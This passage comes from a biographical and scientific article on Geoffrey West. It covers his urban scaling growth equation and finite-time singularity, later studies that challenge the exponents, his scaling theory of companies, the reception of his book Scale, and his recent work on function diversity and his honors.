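To get from exponents to a forecast, the 2007 paper adapted the equation that West had used for growing animals. A city of N people has resources Y0 × N^b, which it spends on upkeep and growth. If maintaining one person costs R per year and adding a new one costs E, then Y0 × N^b = R × N + E × dN/dt, where dN/dt is the number of people added per year. Rearranged, this is

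dN/dt = (Y0/E) × N^b − (R/E) × N.

If b is below 1, the population levels off at (Y0/R)^(1/(1−b)), just as an animal stops growing at its adult size. If b = 1 and Y0 exceeds R, the population grows exponentially at the rate (Y0 − R)/E.

If b is above 1, the outcome depends on the city's initial population. Below (R/Y0)^(1/(b−1)), the city cannot meet its upkeep and shrinks. Above that threshold, its resources exceed its upkeep by a growing margin, and its population becomes infinite within a finite time, which is called a finite-time singularity.

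For example, a city with b = 1.15 and no upkeep might start out growing by 2 percent a year. Its growth rate is proportional to N^0.15, so it rises by 11 percent each time the population doubles, and each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first takes about 33 years, the second 30 and the third 27. Infinitely many such intervals add up to a finite time, 1/((b−1) × 0.02) = 1/(0.15 × 0.02), or about 333 years.

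Upkeep brings the date closer if the initial growth rate stays the same. The paper interprets E/R as the time a person takes to become productive, about 20 years, which gives the city in the example 167 years. The paper's estimate for a large city is a few decades. Taking b = 1.1 and Y0 = R reproduces its figure of about 50 years for a city of a million, but such a city would already be growing by about 15 percent a year.

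West and his co-authors argued that a city would run out of resources before reaching the singularity, and would then stagnate and collapse unless a major innovation changed the constants and started a new cycle. Since the new cycle starts with more people, its singularity should arrive sooner, after a time proportional to N^(1−b). They concluded that major innovations must come at ever shorter intervals to keep a city growing. They offered the history of New York as evidence, finding successively shorter periods of accelerating growth, which fit the equation with b = 1.09. They cited Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* for waves of technological change.

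### Whether the exponents survive other boundaries

Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, tested how much the results depend on where a city ends. They built cities in England and Wales out of 8,850 small electoral districts. They joined neighboring districts above a chosen population density, then added districts from which at least a chosen share of people commuted in. By varying these thresholds, they drew more than 20,000 different maps of city boundaries.

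Total income grew in proportion to population on every map, although the theory predicts superlinear growth. Patents were superlinear on some maps, but the exponent changed with the boundaries and the minimum city size. It was above 1 when the authors included places of more than 10,000 people, but they could not distinguish it from 1 when they included only those above 50,000. Some cities of more than 180,000 people had no patents in ten years. The authors suggest that London's dominance may make the country hard to divide into separate cities, and therefore an unusually hard test of the theory.

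Results from elsewhere fit the theory better. In *Tomography of scaling*, Barthelemy (2019) compared cities pair by pair instead of relying on one fitted line. He confirmed that British income is close to linear, with an exponent of 1.01, but found clear departures from linearity in the United States, where the exponent is 1.11 for GDP and 0.85 for miles of road. Ribeiro and Netto show more than 550 exponents from 70 papers, which cluster around 0.85, 1 and 1.15, as the 2007 categories would suggest. So the three groups seem to be real as averages, but the British data count against a universal law. In *A unified theory of urban living*, Bettencourt and West (2010) said they did not know whether one of their regularities held in very rapidly developing cities, such as those of China and India.

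The choice of city boundaries also affects measured infrastructure scaling. *Intra-settlement scaling across the urban–rural continuum*, a 2026 study of the United States, finds that extending cities into their thinly populated fringes often moves sublinear exponents toward 1.

### Whether they describe one city over time

The growth equation needs an exponent that describes a single city as it grows, but the 2007 paper measured its exponents by comparing different cities at about the same time. Bettencourt also went from comparing cities to predicting the growth of one when he told Scientific American's *If You Can Make it There* that the laws suggest how "your city will behave as it grows". But if the most productive people move to the largest cities, those cities will be richer per head even if growth by itself makes no city richer.

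In *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, Marquis and Barthelemy (2026) found that the two exponents can differ a lot. They followed 19 cities over time, and each city's built-up area grew roughly in proportion to its population, sometimes with a change of slope partway. When the cities are compared with one another, area grows with population to a power of about 0.5 to 0.7. This lower exponent reflects differences in density between the cities rather than each city getting denser as it grows.

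For wages in 363 American metropolitan areas, they found an exponent of 1.13 across cities in 2006, but an average of 4 to 5 within individual cities over time. The second figure should be read with caution because wages rise over the decades for reasons unrelated to a city's size, and Bettencourt and others had already warned that such trends can make exponents measured over time very large.

Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, made a more informative comparison by removing the national trend. The exponent for personal income is 1.071 ± 0.018 across 381 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2019, but 1.013 ± 0.040 within cities, so income may be proportional to population. He also proved that data from a single year cannot determine the exponent if each city may have its own constant Y0, because differences in the constants can mimic any exponent. Even with the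 best possible method, distinguishing theories whose exponents differ by 0.05 would take about two decades of data on all 381 areas, or centuries to millennia of data on one city.

In the example above, replacing 1.15 with 1.013 moves the singularity from 333 years away to about 3,800, and an exponent of exactly 1 produces no singularity. Kirkley's estimate does assume that a city's unusual prosperity has no effect on its later population, for instance by attracting migrants. West's equation assumes that resources drive population growth, so the two approaches differ in more than the value of b. Still, anyone who uses 1.15 in the growth equation now has to explain why it should hold within a city.

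### Whether the singularity predicts anything

With b = 1.15, the city in the example would outgrow the world's present population after about 247 years if it started with a million people. The equation must therefore fail long before its singularity, as West and his co-authors accepted. They claimed that before then, either the city collapses or an innovation restarts its growth.

The equation does not establish this. It holds constant R and E, the resources needed to maintain a person and to add one, but the same paper reports that housing costs rise superlinearly, roughly in line with wealth. If R and E both rise as N^0.15, the extra factors cancel and growth is only exponential. The shortening of the intervals is also less certain than it looks, because it requires the constants to stay much the same from one cycle to the next, and the innovation is supposed to change them. Without upkeep,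 the time to the singularity depends only on b and the growth rate at the restart, so an innovation that restarted a city at 2 percent a year would give it another 333 years, whatever its size.

The equation also implies that, above the threshold, larger cities should always grow faster in percentage terms. *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (Musso, Rybski and colleagues, 2026) checked this kind of pattern using satellite images of the world since 1975 and American census records since 1850. Large cities do grow fastest early in a country's urbanization, but later, cities of all sizes grow at similar rates. This fits an exponent near 1 better than endless acceleration, at least for countries that have largely urbanized. Helbing, one of West's co-authors in 2007, also co-authored this study.

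The argument has nevertheless spread. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (2022) extends it to whole civilizations, as a possible reason why astronomers have found no civilizations beyond Earth. West has also kept to it, and a paper on companies that he co-wrote the same year repeats that cities grow toward a finite-time singularity.

### Companies

In 2007 West and his co-authors thought their conclusions would very likely extend to companies, which would then also need innovations at an accelerating rate. *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (Zhang, Kempes and colleagues, 2022), with West as the last author, later reported a different pattern among 31,553 companies listed in the United States between 1950 and 2018 and 3,160 listed in China between 1996 and 2020. With company size measured by assets, A, net income grows as about A^0.85 in the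 United States and A^0.83 in China, so larger companies earn less per dollar of assets.

A company's assets grow by its net income plus whatever it adds to its debts and other liabilities. In the United States, liabilities are on average a constant fraction k of assets, about half. This gives dA/dt = c × A^0.85/(1 − k), where c is a constant, so borrowing roughly doubles the growth rate. Because the exponent is below 1, assets grow as a power of time, t^(1/(1−0.85)), or about t^6.7. A correction for smaller companies lowers the power to 5.8. A company on this curve grows by about 58 percent a year at age ten and 5.8 percent a year at age 100. In China, liabilities grow slightly faster than assets, with an exponent of 1.09, and the equation has to be solved numerically.

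They also used the exponents measured across companies to predict each company's growth from its first recorded size, a check missing from the argument about cities. The predictions agreed well with the data overall. Coca-Cola stayed close to its predicted curve, but Apple grew much faster than predicted.

Unlike an animal, a company in this theory never reaches a maximum size. Real companies nevertheless disappear, and their lifespans follow an exponential distribution, which means that an old company is about as likely to disappear in the coming year as a young one. The theory does not predict when a company will disappear. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies disappear because they merge, sell themselves to competitors or fail because of rising maintenance costs. They suspect that the market as a whole grows exponentially, while the average company does not, because new companies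 constantly replace old ones.

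## The book "Scale", later work and honors

Before the 2022 paper, West had written about the growth and death of companies in *Scale*, a popular book about what he called the "universal laws" of organisms, cities, economies and companies. Penguin Press published it on May 16, 2017, according to Kirkus Reviews. West was 76 and had been lecturing on much of its argument for ten years.

### From lectures to a book

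West's curriculum vitae lists public lectures starting in 1990, when he spoke in San Francisco about dark matter. In December 1991 he gave one in Santa Fe called "Fun with Size and Scale; Elephants, Quarks and the Early Universe". In 2007, the year of his main paper on cities, the phrase "from cells to cities" started to appear in his lecture titles, and his audiences changed. He spoke at Fidelity Investments and Google that year, at a leaders' forum in Dubai in 2008 and at Yahoo in 2010.

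Most of the book's themes were public by the summer of 2011. In May the website Edge published a talk by West (2011), *Why Cities Keep Growing, Corporations and People Always Die*, in which he asked whether the methods he had used in biology could produce a predictive theory of the birth and death of companies. In July he gave a TED talk in Edinburgh, "The Surprising Math of Cities and Corporations", and a seminar for the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco with almost the same title as the Edge talk. The TED talk had more than a million views by 2014.

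The book took another six years. The Santa Fe Institute's announcement, *Geoffrey West’s long-anticipated book Scale emerges* (2017), describes a volume of almost 500 pages with 81 figures and no equations. West wrote in the postscript that he had taken seriously the physicist Ernest Rutherford's saying that a theory you cannot explain to a bartender is probably no good. By 2019 the book had been translated into Chinese, Dutch, Finnish, German, Italian and Swedish.

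### The argument of the book

One of West's starting points is Galileo's argument that as an animal of fixed shape gets bigger, its weight grows with its volume, but the strength of its legs grows only with their cross-section. Beyond some size its legs would give way, so Godzilla could not exist.

West then turns to supply networks, the 3/4 exponent for metabolic rate, and time. Mammals' life span rises with body mass as M^(1/4), which cancels the fall in heart rate, so a mouse and an elephant should have about the same number of heartbeats in a lifetime. *The one scale that rules them all* (Ouellette, 2017) gives West's figure for people today as roughly three billion, or 70 beats a minute for 80 years.

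In the book, West attributes the superlinear exponents of cities, which the 2007 paper had measured but not derived, to social interactions that reinforce one another (Banavar, 2018, *An intriguing take on complexity*). His evidence includes telephone records from Britain and Portugal. In both countries the number of conversations grows as city population to the power 1.15, according to Freeman Dyson's review in The New York Review of Books. That is close to the typical exponent for wages and patents. But British income does not seem to fit this explanation, because Arcaute and colleagues and then Barthelemy found it to be almost exactly proportional to population. Unless the studies drew city boundaries very differently, more conversation does not seem to be enough to make a city richer per head.

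West argues that companies resemble animals more than cities do. Companies grow quickly when young, slow down as they mature, and eventually go bankrupt or merge with another company. Growth makes cities more diverse, and they can recover from disasters as severe as the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Companies become more uniform and more averse to risk as they grow, so a shock that a city would survive can destroy them.

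A city's open-ended growth leads to a finite-time singularity, which the city can escape only through major innovations that come faster and faster. West compares this to jumping from one accelerating treadmill to another. Thousands of years separated the Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages, but he counts only two decades between the computer age and the information age, and he expects another major shift within 20 to 30 years. This prediction would be hard to test because the growth equation doesn't determine which innovations count as major. Counting computers and the internet as a single shift, for example, would give a longer interval.

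West's singularity is a date that growth cannot reach, and each major innovation replaces it with a later one. It differs from the technological singularity of Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, in which machines more intelligent than people transform the world; West's equation does not involve machines. Dyson nevertheless introduced the idea through Kurzweil's book. Banavar instead pointed to a 2001 paper that West cites, by the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, on finite-time singularities in world population and in economic and financial indices.

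The book goes furthest beyond the papers in a chapter called "The Vision of a Grand Unified Theory of Sustainability". In particle physics, a grand unified theory combines the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces. West wanted something comparable for energy, the environment, cities and the economy, because he thought they depended on one another too much to be treated separately. In January 2018 he told Physics Today that he was still trying to build a mathematical framework that was realistic and could make predictions. He wanted it to show whether open-ended economic growth is possible, and remarked that any physicist would expect something to collapse.

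### What the reviewers disputed

Ouellette, writing in Physics World, found West's case "rigorous and convincing", though she complained that he repeated himself. Banavar, who had proposed a rival explanation of the 3/4 exponent, was less convinced. He rejected the claim that the exponent requires fractal networks, but he was more troubled that West presented the story "as if the case has been closed". This criticism is fair whether or not Banavar's own theory is right, since one of West's collaborators had helped to show in 2008 that the original model needed amending. Banavar also said that West did not address why evolution had settled on two very different body plans: animals have a heart and a surface area that grows as volume to the power 2/3, while trees have no pump and a surface area that grows in proportion to volume. He still called the book "an inspiring celebration of complex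 systems".

Dyson thought that West stated his laws well and supported them with good evidence but explained too little. In 1618 Johannes Kepler discovered that the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun grows as the diameter of its orbit to the power 3/2, and in 1687 Isaac Newton explained why. Dyson wrote that the Santa Fe researchers could play Kepler but came nowhere near Newton. Four months earlier, West had used the same comparison to criticize biologists, telling Physics Today that accepting a mere model as an explanation was almost like saying that Kepler's laws explain the movement of planets. The part of his book about cities is open to the same criticism. The part about mammals offers a derivation, which Dyson accepted, although many biologists do not.

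In the same interview, West defended general theories against researchers who care about one particular system. He said a theory is idealized and provides a baseline for seeing how a particular system deviates from it. This is a reasonable defense of the work on mammals, but for cities the baseline is a line fitted to the data, and its slope depends partly on where researchers draw the city boundaries.

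In a later review, *A Review of Geoffrey West’s ‘Scale’* (Economics from the Top Down, 2021), Blair Fix objected to the word "universal" in the subtitle. He recommended the book for its data but argued that its conclusions often went beyond them. He cited a 2019 study by Ian Hatton and colleagues in which a single line through all non-plant life has a slope of 0.96, and concluded that the 3/4 exponent holds only for mammals and birds. This evidence does not fully support his conclusion, because a line through many groups can have a slope near 1 even if the slope within each group is lower. Similarly, comparing cities can give a different exponent from following one city over time. A physicist replied in the comments that "universal" is a technical term for behavior that all members of a class share, and that reptiles might simply belong to another class. That definition would justify the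 word, but West and his colleagues had intended their theory to cover single-celled organisms as well.

Fix also questioned what some of the measures mean. He argued that patents measure the privatization of ideas rather than innovation. The exponent for patents would still describe innovation if inventors everywhere patented the same share of their ideas, but it would be too high if those in large cities patented more readily. He made a similar point about income, which West treats as a sign of productivity. People in small towns do more for each other without payment (Fix's mother cut his hair until he was 18), so some of the higher income in large cities may come from paying for things that people elsewhere do for free.

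Two of Dyson's other objections drew more on his own view of history. He argued from genetic drift, the random change in a population's genes, which is inversely proportional to the square root of population. If ten million people lived in a thousand isolated villages of 10,000, each village would drift about 32 times as fast as a single population of ten million. One village might then produce a cluster of geniuses by luck, and Dyson suggested that this had helped Athens, Venice, Florence and Manchester to change the world while they were still small. But these cities were trading centers that attracted outsiders, so they are poor examples of genetic isolation. He was more persuasive in suggesting that the most important ideas may not begin in large cities, a question that counts of patents and telephone calls cannot settle.

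Dyson also compared West's grand unified theory of sustainability to Marx's dialectical materialism, because he expected the theory to dictate how people live. The comparison seems unfair, since West was still trying to turn the project into mathematics. Dyson rightly complained, though, that West leaves the sustainable society to the reader's imagination.

### Research since 2017

West has remained at the Santa Fe Institute, where he was Shannan Distinguished Professor by November 2018. Early that year he described two new projects to Physics Today. With colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, he was studying why people sleep about eight hours rather than three or four, and whether changes in sleep between infancy and adulthood could reveal how the brain develops. He and Van Savage had published a quantitative theory of mammalian sleep in 2007. He was also studying the structure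 of hunter-gatherer societies and why people settled to farm. He had published his first paper in an anthropology journal in 2017.

West has become more cautious about the scope of his work on companies. Fix had complained that the book drew conclusions about all companies from a database of public ones, which tend to be large and profitable. The 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues uses the same database, but its title mentions only public companies, and they warn that private ones may differ significantly. The main analysis also leaves out cases in which a company lost money, although Zhang and colleagues report that including short-term losses hardly changes the exponents.

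West's most recent major paper appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in February 2026, when he was 85. Yang, Holehouse and colleagues had released a first version in 2022 as *Scaling Laws for Function Diversity and Specialization*. They asked how the number of different functions in a system grows with its size. In companies, government agencies and cities, they counted different occupations. In universities, they compared the number of academic programs with the number of faculty, and in single-celled organisms, the number of different proteins with the total number of proteins.

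D grows as a sublinear power of N in every system except cities. The exponent is 0.35 for bacteria and archaea, 0.46 for Norwegian companies, 0.50 for US federal agencies, and 0.52 to 0.57 for US universities. With an exponent of 0.50, an agency 100 times as large as another has about ten times as many occupations. The pattern resembles Heaps' law in linguistics, which describes how the number of different words grows with the length of a text.

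In 422 American metropolitan areas, D instead grows as the logarithm of the working population, N: D = 128 ln N + c, where c is a constant. Each doubling of N therefore adds about 89 occupations. At the average population growth of 0.71 percent a year, a city's predicted gain is about 0.9 occupations a year. This again uses a comparison between cities to predict how one city will change, although the logarithmic relation is stable over time. The count also relies on a standard list of occupations, so a very large city may eventually run out of new ones, which could account for some of the flattening.

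Yang and colleagues adapted the Yule-Simon model to explain both patterns. In the basic model, each newcomer to a system either starts a new function, with a fixed probability, or joins an existing one, with a probability proportional to how common that function already is. The number of functions then grows in proportion to the system's size, which is faster than observed. They therefore added one parameter for how strongly existing functions discourage new ones and another for how much a function's popularity attracts newcomers. The systems differ mainly in how new functions arise. Federal agencies tend to make sure they cover every function they need, while in cities the growth of existing occupations slows the creation of new ones. Cells are in between. Once a function exists, it grows in much the same way in all the systems.

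These results are in tension with West's claim in the book that cities diversify as they grow while companies become more uniform. At least by the number of occupations, a company twice as large as another has about 38 percent more occupations (2^0.46 = 1.38), while each doubling of a city's size adds the same number, a shrinking share of the total. Santa Fe Institute's *New study helps explain how complex systems grow* compares companies and agencies to organisms, with clear boundaries and unified goals, and cities to ecosystems. West said there that the systems share "underlying regularities shaping how complexity builds".

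### Honors

West's main honors, most of which he lists in his curriculum vitae, are:

| Year | Honor | Given by | Field or work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Mercer Award | Ecological Society of America | Ecology |
| 2005 | Weldon Memorial Prize | University of Oxford | Mathematical biology |
| 2006 | Glenn Award | Glenn Foundation for Medical Research | Aging |
| 2006 | Time 100 | Time magazine | General influence |
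| 2007 | Breakthrough idea of the year | Harvard Business Review | Cities and companies |
| 2013 | Leo Szilard Award | American Physical Society | Physics for the benefit of society |
| 2018 | Los Alamos Medal | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Contributions to science |

Even the honors from physicists recognized his later work more than his particle physics. When he received the Szilard Award in Denver, he lectured on scaling laws from cells to cities. Terry Wallace, the director of Los Alamos, praised him for "work in scaling theory" that had changed several disciplines, the Santa Fe Institute reported.
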